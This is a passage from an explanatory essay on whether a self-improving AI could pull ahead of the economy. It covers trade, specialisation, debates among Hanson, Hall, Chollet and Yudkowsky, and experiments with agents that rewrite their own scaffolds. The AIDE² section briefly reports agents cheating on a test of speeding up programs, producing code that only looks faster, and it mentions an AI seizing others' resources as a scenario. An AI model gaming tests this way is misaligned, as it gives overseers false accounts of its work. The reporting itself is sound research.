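Hall's argument depends on treating the AI as one worker with the productivity of one person. He finds it circular to assume superhuman ability at the start, but he doesn't show that an AI would stay at the human level for long. He also considers an AI that a laboratory houses for free and that could spend all its time on self-improvement. He answers that laboratories have few resources. That was true of the ones he had in mind in 2009, but large AI companies now have far more computing power.

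An AI could benefit from trade even if it were better than everyone else at everything. Suppose that in a week it can make either 10 reasoning modules or 5 design tools, while outsiders can make either 2 modules or 4 tools. The AI gives up 2 modules for each tool it makes. Outsiders give up only half a module per tool, so they have a comparative advantage in tools, even though the AI makes them faster.

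If the price is one module per tool, the AI can get 4 tools by making 4 modules, which takes 0.4 weeks instead of the 0.8 weeks it would need to make the tools itself. The outsiders spend one week making the 4 tools and receive modules that would have taken them two weeks. Any price between half a module and two modules per tool would benefit both sides.

Time can reverse this result. Buying saves the AI 0.4 weeks of work, or about 67 hours. If the purchase holds it up for longer than that, because it has to wait for delivery and can't do anything else useful in the meantime, it should make the tools itself. The limit gets tighter as the AI gets faster:

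| Speed of the AI | Time to make 4 tools | Time to make 4 modules in exchange | Longest delay worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.8 weeks | 0.4 weeks | 0.4 weeks (about 67 hours) |
| 10 times faster | 0.08 weeks | 0.04 weeks | 0.04 weeks (under 7 hours) |
| 100 times faster | 0.008 weeks | 0.004 weeks | 0.004 weeks (about 40 minutes) |

The comparative advantage is the same in every row, since the AI always gives up 2 modules to make a tool. But a faster AI loses more by waiting. Outsiders could still sell it things they had in stock or that it had ordered well in advance. They would find it hard to sell it anything designed to order, which an AI redesigning itself might want most.

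Trade also requires outsiders to keep control of what they own. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person swaps one video for two hamburgers, the AI saves 10 joules and the person saves 10,000. But if the AI could take the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 2,000 hamburgers with them. So it matters that Hanson's description of a local explosion includes theft as well as innovation.

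An AI that respects property can undergo a local explosion only if self-improvement is the fastest way to become more capable. If trading is faster, an AI that trades will overtake one that works alone, and the trading AI's progress will depend on its suppliers' progress.

In practice an AI could do both. Suppose its capability is proportional to H^α × S^β, where H is the hardware it has bought, S is the software it has written for itself, and α and β measure how much each contributes. It spends a share s of its effort on software and the rest on earning money for hardware, so that S is proportional to s and H to 1 − s. Capability is then highest when

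s = β/(α + β).

If hardware and software matter equally, the AI should spend half its effort on each. Cheaper chips let it buy more hardware but don't change the split, because the formula doesn't include their price. So the AI never stops trading, however good it becomes at writing software.

The formula assumes that software improvements aren't for sale. If projects shared or licensed them, any company could assemble a leading AI from parts on the market, and no project would be likely to get far ahead. If the leading project kept them secret, it could build a large advantage while buying its chips from the same suppliers as everyone else.

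### AIs that trade mainly with each other

Although Hall thought a lone AI would fall behind, he expected a community of AIs to grow very quickly. In one of his examples, the 30,000 researchers create an AI that can do their job, replace themselves with 30,000 copies of it, and spend their salaries on renting computers to run the copies. Chips get cheaper, so the same salaries pay for more computing every year. The AIs also make their own software more efficient at roughly the same rate. After ten years they do the work of about 5 billion people, so their capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 every year.

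Hall regarded this as an upper limit. He did not expect a whole profession to resign and hand over its pay. Most technologies improve quickly at first and then level off, and he expected the slowest-improving input, such as memory or communications, to hold back the rest.

Hall thought that such a community might come to trade and communicate only with itself because people would be too slow, as Sotala explains in *Disjunctive AI scenarios*. Sotala imagines a digital mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person and needs a job done. The wait feels like an hour if another digital mind does the job, but a month and a half if a person does it. This is the delay problem from the worked example, and the AIs solve it by finding faster trading partners instead of giving up trade.

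Sotala notes that the advantage applies only to mental work, and that an AI might as well order manufactured goods from people. *Human-AGI Integration and Trade* suggests that this trade might be temporary. At first the AIs would trade with people for things they didn't know how to make. Over time they would acquire the knowledge and resources to make them, including those for building computers, and would no longer need to trade.

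Whether this counts as a local explosion depends on who owns the AIs. If they belonged to thousands of companies, the whole economy would speed up, much as Hanson expects. If one company owned them all, its project could outpace the rest of the world, but through an internal economy of specialised AIs rather than a single agent.

Hall had already made clear in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that he did not object to self-improvement as such. He considered why programs meant to learn without limit had always stalled. He noted that individual people have limited memories and eventually die, but that there seems to be no limit to what the scientific community can learn. If engineers can build a machine with human-level intelligence, he argued, they can also build one that emulates the scientific community. But he wondered whether a single mind might suffice if it were clever enough. A speeded-up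 AI with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially.

In a comment on Sotala's post, the AI theorist Vadim Kosoy argued that a society's abilities grow much more slowly than its population, because people communicate slowly and have to coordinate. He therefore thought it would be less surprising than it sounds for a single AI to be much more intelligent than all of humanity, especially since the AI would start with all the knowledge humanity had accumulated. He added that nobody knows how intelligence scales. His argument would apply less to a community of AIs if they could exchange information much faster than people do.

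### Factories, energy and know-how

Intel improves itself but still depends on the rest of the economy. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who in 2010 described Intel as a kind of self-improving superintelligence. Its staff used computers to design new chips, which went into faster computers that ran better simulations and did more of the design work. Hundreds of people still worked on each chip. According to Naam, growth at both Intel and Google slowed as the companies got larger.

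Intel's example supports Naam's conclusion that self-improvement doesn't always lead to runaway growth, but it doesn't show that runaway growth is impossible. A company's sales can slow because it runs out of customers, even while its products keep improving quickly. Intel also needed people for every round of improvement, and a project whose AI could replace them might behave differently.

Vinding argues that even with a million times as many agents writing software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon hold such a project back, and that it would then have to advance the whole economy. He thinks the question of whether intelligence can explode is really whether the economy can.

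Suppose each new version of an AI takes ten months, with six months for software work and four for building and installing new hardware. If AI reduced the software work to nothing, the next version would still take four months, so the project would be 2.5 times as fast, however many agents it had. It could go faster for a while by improving only its software, but it would be limited to the chips it already owned.

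In a passage that Sotala quotes, Vinding also argues that people have never written down most of what they do at work. An oil rig operator knows how to turn the right knobs without being able to explain it fully. An AI couldn't deduce this tacit knowledge from a few principles, so it would have to learn by trial and error or keep relying on the people who have it.

Sotala replies that tacit knowledge is largely pattern recognition, which AI has become good at. He cites DeepMind's AI, which improved the power efficiency of Google's data centres by 15 per cent even though they were already highly efficient. DeepMind could also ask Google to install more sensors where the system lacked information. Sotala expects companies to reorganise themselves around AI in this way until the old human know-how no longer matters. Amazon, for example, arranges a warehouse by algorithm and uses a computer to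 direct the workers.

This is a good answer for workplaces that companies have already filled with sensors. But Sotala assumes several decades of such changes before human-level AI arrives. If it arrives sooner, more know-how will still be in people's heads. Even after an AI has learned how to run a factory, it still has to wait for the factory to make things.

### Whether any project has pulled ahead

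If self-improvement gave one project a growing advantage, the leading AI company should be getting further ahead of its rivals. Hanson looked for signs of this in his 2022 post *Foom Update* and found that the latest AI systems had done almost no self-improvement, and that the best were not much better than the second and third best. He admitted that the architecture of these systems seemed to matter a good deal, though not obviously more than it had for earlier ones. He thought the evidence was weak because he believed very advanced AI was still far off.

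His observation about self-improvement is out of date, since AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, but his observation that the competition is close has held up better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes in which company had the most capable model from February 2024 through June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. No company gained a lasting lead in those 29 months, even though all of them were using AI to help with programming.

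The count is a limited test of a local explosion. The lead can change just because companies release their models at different times, and a company may have a better model that it hasn't released. The competition was also among a few very well-funded companies, so the count doesn't show that progress was spread evenly across the economy. And because the count compares whole companies, each with a large staff and many copies of its models, it can't show what one agent could do alone.

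Yudkowsky's prediction is also about what happens after an AI becomes good enough at improving AI to drive the process itself. He could accept all 17 changes and say that no company had reached that point. The figures are therefore stronger evidence against the claim that a lead was already compounding than against the claim that one could start compounding later.

Hall offered another reason why progress might speed up without any one project outpacing the rest. Commenting on Muehlhauser's page in 2016, he agreed that Hanson was probably right about foom, and compared AI with early aviation. Hardly anyone invested in aircraft before 1910. Once people saw that aircraft worked, the field attracted a great deal of money and talent, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international services. Hall expected successful AI to attract investment in the same way, which would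 produce better AI and attract more investment. This feedback depends on investors, who can fund a leader's rivals as well as the leader.

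## Would a single machine mind need to divide its work as people do?

Hanson and Hall expected AI projects to depend on one another through markets. In *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, argued more basically that no individual person will create a superhuman AI, and that no individual AI will be able to create a better one either. If he is right, even an AI with every human skill would have to work as one contributor among many.

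### Ability that lies outside the brain

In passages quoted in Yudkowsky's reply on MIRI's website, Chollet describes the brain as one module in a much larger system. He says most of what people can do depends on things outside their heads, such as books, mathematics, computers and other people. His evidence includes children who grew up in the wild and could no longer learn to speak after they rejoined society. He also argues that if the brain were the main limit on what a person can achieve, people with exceptionally high IQs would solve problems that nobody else could, and he thinks they don't. He concludes that "civilization as a whole" will create superhuman AI, and that the AIs will contribute to civilisation much as people do.

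Chollet adds two obstacles. One is the burden of knowledge, which Jones looked for in patent records. The other is that the parts of a system become harder to coordinate as they get smarter. Chollet applies this to the parts of a brain as well as to people, so in his view a single mind would still have difficulty coordinating its own parts.

Vinding reaches a similar conclusion by treating intelligence as a collection of tools, which for him include the brain's specialised abilities, hands and vocal cords, physical equipment, and the ideas people get from each other. In a passage that Sotala reprints, he compares a tribe of thirty humans with a tribe of thirty chimpanzees and says that both have about equally little control over the earth. He thinks humans differ in their ability to accumulate information, especially through language, but that it takes millions of them cooperating to turn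 this modest ability into mathematics and computers. He also compares intelligence to a country's GDP, which is a single, informative number but the product of countless activities. He asks why people should expect intelligence to explode when it reaches a certain level, since they don't expect this of GDP.

The two tribes illustrate how much people owe to accumulated knowledge, but a mind could need that knowledge without needing colleagues. The individual brain is also necessary, as Vinding accepts, since a chimpanzee couldn't learn physics even with a library and a school. An AI would be in a different position from either tribe, because developers can train it on much of what earlier generations wrote down.

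Some knowledge, though, has never been written down. Vinding's examples include reading faces, which people know far more about than any book contains. Sotala, who thinks tacit knowledge is mostly pattern recognition, replied in 2017 that computers already outperformed people at recognising faces, were starting to match them at interpreting expressions, and could identify rare medical syndromes from facial features. The programs had learned this from data, without anyone explaining it.

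But the data have to exist. Sotala cites a rule of thumb from the textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) that a deep-learning program needs at least 10 million labelled examples to match or exceed human performance. There are more than 10 million photographs of faces, but far fewer chip factories or full-scale training runs. The rule is out of date for language models, which can often learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions. Even so, an engineer's feel for why a huge training run is failing comes from experience that few people have and that companies mostly keep to themselves. An AI inside one of those companies could learn from the company's records, while an AI outside would need help from people with that experience.

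### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thinks the word "individual" adds nothing to Chollet's argument, since a hundred agents that act coherently have the same effect on the world as one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects to treating a group as a single agent. Someone dealing with several agents can consult one or its competitor, but loses that option if they are really a single agent.

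Yudkowsky agrees that science hasn't sped up much recently, but he blames human bureaucracies and doesn't expect "a single unified agent" to have the same trouble. His argument therefore also depends on the distinction between one agent and many, because a hundred agents might have that trouble.

Suppose that people can build an AI only if a certain number of them cooperate for a certain time, with a certain stock of books and computers. Yudkowsky's more important point is that this number depends on what human brains are like. Evolution didn't specialise them for programming, people exchange information through speech, and every newborn has to start learning from scratch. He asks why an AI with a larger and faster mind, direct connections to its own software tools and perhaps a special talent for programming couldn't get more done than all of human civilisation.

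Yudkowsky thinks Chollet needs a general rule that if civilisation has worked hard on a problem and got a certain distance, no single agency can get much further alone. Chess is a counterexample, because IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Chollet could answer that the rule holds for designing AI even though it fails for chess, but Yudkowsky asks what makes AI design different. One possible difference is that Chollet's claim is about building a system, whereas Deep Blue only had to play chess after a team of engineers had built it.

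Yudkowsky thinks the evidence from high IQs is weak because people's brains are so alike. Einstein's brain wasn't a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster, so his achievements are little guide to what such a mind could do. Human and chimpanzee brains differ more, and the two species' achievements differ enormously. As for coordination inside a brain, he points out that the brains of human ancestors grew over the last few million years. Larger brains would probably not have spread if the extra parts had mostly interfered with each other, and he infers that the returns to brain size were increasing.

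These replies work well against the claim that one machine could never do what now takes a civilisation, but they help less in estimating how many workers a machine project would need. If a project needs a thousand people because of human limits, a machine project without those limits might need a hundred workers, or two, or one.

### Evidence from chess and Go

In Kasparov versus the World, Garry Kasparov, the world's best chess player, played a game against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. According to Yudkowsky, Kasparov won even though his opponents had thousands of times as much brain matter. Yudkowsky concludes that human minds combine inefficiently, presumably because speech carries so little information.

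A single game is not much evidence, and Kasparov may have won because he was a better player than any of his opponents, however well they coordinated. A fairer test of coordination would be a game against a team of players as good as he was. Chess also gives a crowd little labour to divide, since everyone is trying to choose the same next move. When a company builds an AI, some people can prepare data while others write the training code, so a large team can benefit from dividing its work in ways that a crowd playing chess can't.

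AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go without studying human games, offers more evidence about learning. Go players had recorded a vast number of games, which DeepMind used for its earlier AlphaGo, and future masters grew up playing against existing ones. AlphaGo Zero had a simpler design and surpassed all the human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky notes that no human could have reinvented Go strategy alone and then beaten the masters. He sees no sharp line between learning Go and learning to do science, and remarks that humanity also taught itself, since it didn't learn from aliens.

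AlphaGo Zero's skill at Go is strong evidence that a high level of skill need not always come from a surrounding culture. It is also relevant to specialisation, because one network learned every phase of the game. But AlphaGo Zero did not learn to design Go programs. People at DeepMind chose the network, wrote the training method and supplied the computers, and the program could not improve any of these.

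Go is also easier to practise than AI research. Its rules are complete and never change, so a computer can simulate games exactly, and every game ends with an undisputed result. Someone designing a new AI has to decide what counts as better and then test for it by experiment. In three days, a program that gets one result per second can learn from 259,200 results in sequence, while a program whose experiments each take a day can learn from only three. With enough computers, the slower program could run many experiments at once, but it couldn't use the result of one to design another in the same batch.

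Some parts of AI research are more like Go. Drexler lists programs that, by 2017, had discovered better components for neural networks and better methods of adjusting their weights. The programs searched through many candidates for ones that performed well. People still had to define the range of candidates, and Drexler expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. Anthropic's test of speeding up training code also has a clear score. A lone AI is most likely to repeat AlphaGo Zero's success on problems like these, where it can measure its progress quickly.

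Even Yudkowsky expects experiments to hold back a fast mind. If AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster, he guesses, progress might be only 50 times as fast. In a simple model where thinking speeds up and experiments don't, this means that waiting for experiments takes about 2 per cent of the time now:

1 / (0.02 + 0.98/1,000) ≈ 48.

If waiting took 20 per cent of the time, the same researchers would be only about five times as fast, and even faster thinking would hardly help them.

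### Which human limits apply to software

People specialise partly because learning a trade takes years. If it takes 10,000 hours, a thousand workers need 10 million hours in total, while a developer can train a model once and copy it. Drexler notes that developers can also collect the experience of many copies working in parallel and use it to train an upgrade for all of them. In Becker and Murphy's model, most of the gain from specialising disappears if one course of training serves every worker.

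Specialising still helps with things an agent learns on the job. If its model's weights are frozen, an agent that spends six hours learning how a large program works has that knowledge only in its working memory or its notes, so a fresh copy starts without it. It makes sense to give related work to the agent that already has the background. Copies of one model can therefore become specialists for the length of a project.

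Long-term memory limits a model much less than it limits a person, but working memory is a more serious problem for the model. Suppose a project has ten parts, and an agent can keep only two of them in view at a time. To check every part against every other, it has to look at 45 pairs. It could write summaries instead, but a summary may leave out the detail that matters, just as a memo between colleagues may. A single agent working in stages can therefore have coordination problems like those of a team.

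Putting every skill into one network can cause trouble too. Further training on one skill sometimes makes a network worse at others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Skills that a job doesn't require also use up computing power. Drexler argues that engineers who optimise an AI for one job will leave the others out, just as they don't design a racing car to carry a busload of passengers. Engineers can also divide the labour inside a single network. In a design called a mixture of experts, a selecting mechanism activates only the parts relevant to the input. Drexler cites research in which this design gave models 100 to 1,000 times the capacity with little extra computation.

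Software can send a whole library in the time it takes a person to say a sentence. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes expects future AIs to go further and merge what their copies have learned. Today's agents mostly send each other text, which they can write and read quickly, but the sender still has to decide what the recipient needs to know.

A model doesn't grow old either, so its developer could spread the cost of training it over an unlimited period of use. In practice, AI companies often replace their models with newly trained ones, and whatever the old copies learned while working is lost unless someone recorded it.

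Unpaid copies of a model have less reason than people to shirk or hold out for better terms, but agents with different instructions can still work against each other. Drexler thinks this can benefit the customer, for example when one agent proposes a design and another looks for faults in it.

Identical copies may make poor critics, however, because they could have the same blind spots. Suppose a designer overlooks 10 per cent of the faults in a design. If an independent checker also overlooks 10 per cent, only 1 per cent of the faults get past both. If the checker overlooks exactly the same faults as the designer, all 10 per cent get through, and adding more checkers of the same kind won't help. If the checker catches four in ten of the faults the designer missed, 6 per cent remain. A developer might get better results by using a different model as the checker, which would be a reason to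 have distinct workers even if each of them had every skill.

### Two changes to the team-size example

Software therefore changes both the gains from specialising and the output lost to coordination. In the invented example based on Becker and Murphy's model, net output per head in a team of n members was 10√n − 0.5n, which was highest with 100 members.

Suppose that better communication halves the cost of coordination and nothing else changes. Net output per head is then

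y = 10√n − 0.25n.

Adding a member still raises each person's output by about 5/√n, but the loss per person is now only 0.25. The gain and loss are equal when √n = 20, so the best team size rises to 400.

Now suppose that coordination costs as much as it did originally, but that every worker is broadly skilled and gains little from concentrating on a few tasks. The square root of n is n to the power 0.5. If output per head rises only with n to the power 0.1, then

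y = 10n^0.1 − 0.5n.

Adding a member raises each worker's output by about 1/n^0.9, which falls to 0.5 when n is about 2.2. The best team therefore has two members, and each produces only about 2 per cent more than someone working alone.

| Output per head | Coordination cost per head | Best team size | Net output per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10√n | 0.5n | 100 | 50 |
| 10√n | 0.25n | 400 | 100 |
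| 10n^0.1 | 0.5n | 2 | 9.7 |
| 10n^0.1 | 0.25n | 5 | 10.5 |

Cheap communication and broad knowledge pull in opposite directions, and copies of an AI model could have both. In general, if output per head is 10n^θ and coordination costs cn per head, the best team size is

n = (10θ/c)^(1/(1−θ)).

With θ at 0.1, broadly skilled workers would go back to teams of 100 only if c fell to about 0.016, roughly a thirtieth of its original value.

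The low output in the last two rows comes from assuming that someone working alone always produces 10. A worker who already had every skill would presumably start higher. If each worker were ten times as productive, an hour spent coordinating would also reduce output by ten times as much, so both terms would grow by the same factor and the best team size would stay the same.

Output per head is a sensible measure when workers are expensive, but an owner in a hurry might care more about the team's total output. For broadly skilled workers with the original coordination loss, total net output is 10n^1.1 − 0.5n², which is highest with about 14 workers. That team produces more than four times as much as a team of two, although each worker is less productive. Since extra copies need only computing power, an AI project might well prefer the larger team. Even workers who each have all the skills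 a project needs may finish it sooner by dividing it up.

### One general learner or many services

Byrnes thinks that a single AI design could learn any trade. He doesn't expect language models ever to reach superintelligence, but thinks researchers will eventually discover an AI that learns more like the brain does. He points out that 8 billion people share roughly one brain design, and that a person who wants to do industrial design can learn it, so nobody has to breed a new subspecies for the job. People who take over an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot also get much better within a few hours. A copy of a general AI could learn its work in the same way, without anyone preparing it for each trade.

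According to Byrnes, the human cortex uses more or less one learning algorithm throughout its 100 million repeating units. The design of the whole brain must also be fairly simple, because it has to fit in the genome. He guesses that once a similar AI could do anything impressive at all, making it superintelligent would take at most about 30 person-years of research. Such a project would need little division of labour among people. It might not need recursive self-improvement either, since a few researchers could do most of the work before their AI could help.

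Nobody has found this algorithm, and Byrnes doesn't expect to win over many sceptics. His comparison with people is also compatible with a division of labour. The same brain design lets people learn every trade, but the 8 billion people who have it still specialise. He imagines the finished superintelligence as a million fast, telepathic clones of the mathematician John von Neumann, which would be a very large workforce. He may be right that any clone could do any job, but a single clone might still be unable to do them all.

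Another of Byrnes's examples also involves a group. He argues that brains do more than imitate, since children who grow up without grammatical language can invent one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language. But those children created it together, and a child alone would have had nobody to sign to.

Drexler expects AI to improve through many distinct services. He describes AI research as a collection of jobs, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips. These jobs are only loosely connected, and none requires an AI that can do everything. As AI automates more of them, it speeds up the research that produces better AI, so the improvement is recursive even though no single agent has to rewrite itself. Drexler thinks putting all the jobs inside one agent would make the system harder to build without making it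 perform better, because combining the parts of a complicated system into one agent doesn't make them simpler.

His system could also take on new trades. If no existing service could do a task, a development service would train one that could. The first use would be slow and expensive, but other customers could then use the new service. In Byrnes's account, however, the worker learns the new trade itself.

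Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet includes an example that helps in comparing general learners with specialists. Two programs have to predict how a coin will land. One is a specialist that always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. The other knows nothing about the coin and follows Laplace's rule of succession. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

If the coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the specialist's estimate is correct from the first toss, while the general program's starts at 50 per cent. After 146 heads and 54 tails, the general program's estimate is 147/202, or 72.8 per cent. If the coin instead lands heads only 7 per cent of the time, the general program's estimate after 14 heads and 186 tails is 15/202, or 7.4 per cent, while the specialist's is still 73 per cent.

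A general learner is at little disadvantage when practice is cheap and early mistakes don't matter. In a chip factory each mistake is expensive, so it could be worth using an AI already trained for the work. Laplace's rule also can't learn that the coin alternates between heads and tails, because it uses only the total number of each. A general AI design might have similar gaps, which a separately designed service could fill.

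Since 2019, general models have taken over many tasks once done by specialised systems. Drexler wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but a single language model can now translate, write programs and plan a journey. He did expect broad knowledge to improve translation, and his account is consistent with several services using the same underlying model. Developers often build agents this way, with a scaffold that sends tasks to different tools or to copies of the model with different instructions.

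Drexler gives examples of loosely connected research jobs but doesn't measure how loose the connections are. People who build benchmarks and people who design chips can mostly work apart, but training code has to suit the chips it runs on, and a new network architecture may require changes to both. An agent that could consider all of this together might avoid mistakes that separate services would make when passing work to each other. For jobs with few connections, it would have no such advantage, and several copies working at once would probably finish sooner.

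## Experiments in which AI agents rewrite themselves

Several research groups have built agents that edit their own scaffolds while the weights of the underlying model stay frozen.

The idea of AI that rewrites itself is older than language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the change will be beneficial. In practice, such proofs are almost never possible. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool, which might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on the model and the task. Later systems therefore try a change and measure the result. In an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer (2024), a language model revised a program for improving other programs, and each revision's score depended on how good those other programs turned out to be.

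### One round of self-modification

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent that runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. At first, the file tool can only show or replace a whole file. As the agent produces new versions of itself, a program outside the agent stores them in an archive.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The program chooses at random, but favours versions that score well and have few children. A version that solves a share α of its test tasks and has n working children gets the weight

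w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

Its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for the whole archive. Suppose that the archive holds three versions:

| Version | Tasks solved | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

Version A is the best, but B is more likely to become a parent because A already has four children. Even C has some chance.

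Next, a second model, OpenAI's o1, decides what to change. It reads the parent's code, the parent's record of a failed task and the hidden tests for that task, then proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The researchers wrote o1's instructions, and the agent can't edit them. The parent then carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.

Finally, the program tests the child. One of the two benchmarks is SWE-bench, in which an agent has to fix problems in existing Python projects. The child gets 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code. If it solves over 40 per cent of these 60 and is among the two best versions so far, it gets another 140. Every child that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it does worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, about half of the children passed this check.

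Keeping the weaker versions proved useful. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their own parents. When the program always chose the highest scorer as the parent, the best result on SWE-bench was 39.7 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the normal system. When it kept no archive and edited the latest working version each time, the best result was 23 per cent.

### Gains and costs

Eighty rounds raised the agent's score on SWE-bench from 20 to 50 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, raised it from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agent had learned to view selected lines of a file and replace specific text. It had also begun to make several attempts at a task and use another model call to pick the best. The finished agents did about as well as or better than open-source agents designed by people, but worse than the best commercial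 ones.

The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000. Much of this must have been spent on testing. Testing one version on 60 tasks costs about $350, so testing the 41 or so child versions that could still edit code would cost more than $14,000.

Some of the improvements also worked with other models. When the researchers put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench, it scored 59.5 per cent, compared with 19 per cent in the original scaffold. OpenAI's o3-mini went from 23 to 33 per cent. The same scaffold doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot. But the scaffold that had evolved on Polyglot, with o3-mini doing the test tasks, barely improved the Claude models' scores on that benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8. Some of the changes may therefore have only fixed weaknesses of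 one model.

### Agents that can edit their own editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at coding tasks also gets better at rewriting its own code. This is reasonable for programming, but it would fail for an agent that writes poetry, since writing better poems wouldn't make it a better programmer. Even among coding agents, a version's own score may be a poor predictor of how good its descendants will be. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, therefore evaluates a version by the success of its whole line of descendants.

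Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, drop the assumption. A hyperagent is a program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including its own code. The system doesn't use o1 to suggest what to change, and the first meta agent is told only to modify any part of the code.

A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and number of model calls. It can't change the model, the tasks, the scoring or the number of rounds, and in the main experiments it couldn't change the rule for choosing parents. On Polyglot, it did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, and its score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent.

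The researchers also tried two tasks that weren't programming exercises, with five runs of 100 rounds. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated robot's movements as the robot learns. The median score rose from 0 to 0.71 for paper review and from 0.06 to 0.372 for reward design.

The rise from zero exaggerates the improvement in paper review, because the first version scored zero only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. An existing human-designed reviewing agent scored 0.63. When the researchers adapted the Darwin Gödel Machine to the new tasks by hand, it scored 0.59 on paper review and 0.348 on reward design, and the differences from the hyperagents were not statistically significant. So the main benefit of hyperagents was that nobody had to adapt them by hand.

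The robot task also tested whether the agents' skill carried over to a new goal. During the run, the agents wrote reward functions for walking forward. In the final test they had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, and most of their reward functions taught it to jump. The hand-adapted system's reward functions often taught it only to stand tall.

Some hyperagents gave themselves a memory. One recorded that its 55th generation was the most accurate reviewer so far but too harsh, that the 64th was better balanced, and that the next step should combine the two. Later versions consulted these notes before making further changes.

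### An editor that people built

The company Weco AI has applied the same approach to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a score to improve, such as the accuracy of a model that the code trains. It tries changes until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's own code. The system accepts a rewrite only if the new agent's average result is better than the best so far.

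The researchers supplied the tasks and two sets of scores. The research agent can see a public score while it works, but the system uses a private score on hidden data to decide whether to accept the rewrite. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting quirks of the test. About a quarter of the rewrites that the system tested and rejected had a higher public score than the best agent.

One eight-day run produced 99 proposed rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The average private score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. In two other runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

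The first version always built on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final version spread its attempts over five strategies, such as cautious changes and complete rewrites, and put a short summary in its prompts instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the first version's, depending on the benchmark, which left more of the budget for further attempts.

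The researchers then compared the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the run:

| Benchmark | First version | Final version | Weco's human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

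The final version beat the first on all four. Its lead over the human-built agent was clear on ALE-Bench but too small to mean much on FML-Bench. The weather result is striking because nothing in the run had involved physics, but it comes from three attempts at one task.

The improvements carried over to stronger models on one benchmark but not reliably on another. On ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final scaffold, while Claude Fable 5, a far more expensive model, scored 1,796 with the first scaffold. On MLE-Bench, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's performance.

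The agents also became less likely to cheat in a separate test, in which they had to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The researchers counted a result as cheating if a program looked faster in isolation but crashed or lost most of its advantage in real training. The cheating rate fell from 55 per cent for the first version to 32 per cent for the last, even though nobody had selected for this.

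However, a separate, human-built agent from Weco, running on Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all 99 rewrites of the research agent, which ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each round edits the last accepted version. But the editing agent stayed the same throughout, so the main run shows one agent repeatedly improving another. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and in hyperagents, the improved versions do the editing themselves.

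### Separate solvers and learners

Recursa, a system from Alibaba, divides the work between two roles that use the same model (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, *Recursa*, 2026). Solvers carry out tasks. Learners study the records of failed attempts and revise the agents' instructions, skills and memories, but not the model or the scaffold's code. A learner keeps an edit only if it fixes some failures without making solvers fail tasks they could already do.

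The tasks came from a benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. The benchmark contains 9,288 files from an invented law firm. They total about 108 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes), far more than one agent can hold in its working memory. The agents learned from 150 tasks, and the researchers tested them on 100 others. Another model marked each answer against a checklist. The researchers had revised 46 checklist items that conflicted with the task or the files.

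A learner can divide the training tasks by topic among several child learners and then merge their revisions. The researchers compared this with a single learner that handled all 150 tasks. An answer had to satisfy every item on its checklist to count as correct:

| Test tasks fully correct | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 30% | 35% |
| After studying the firm's files | 33% | 34% |
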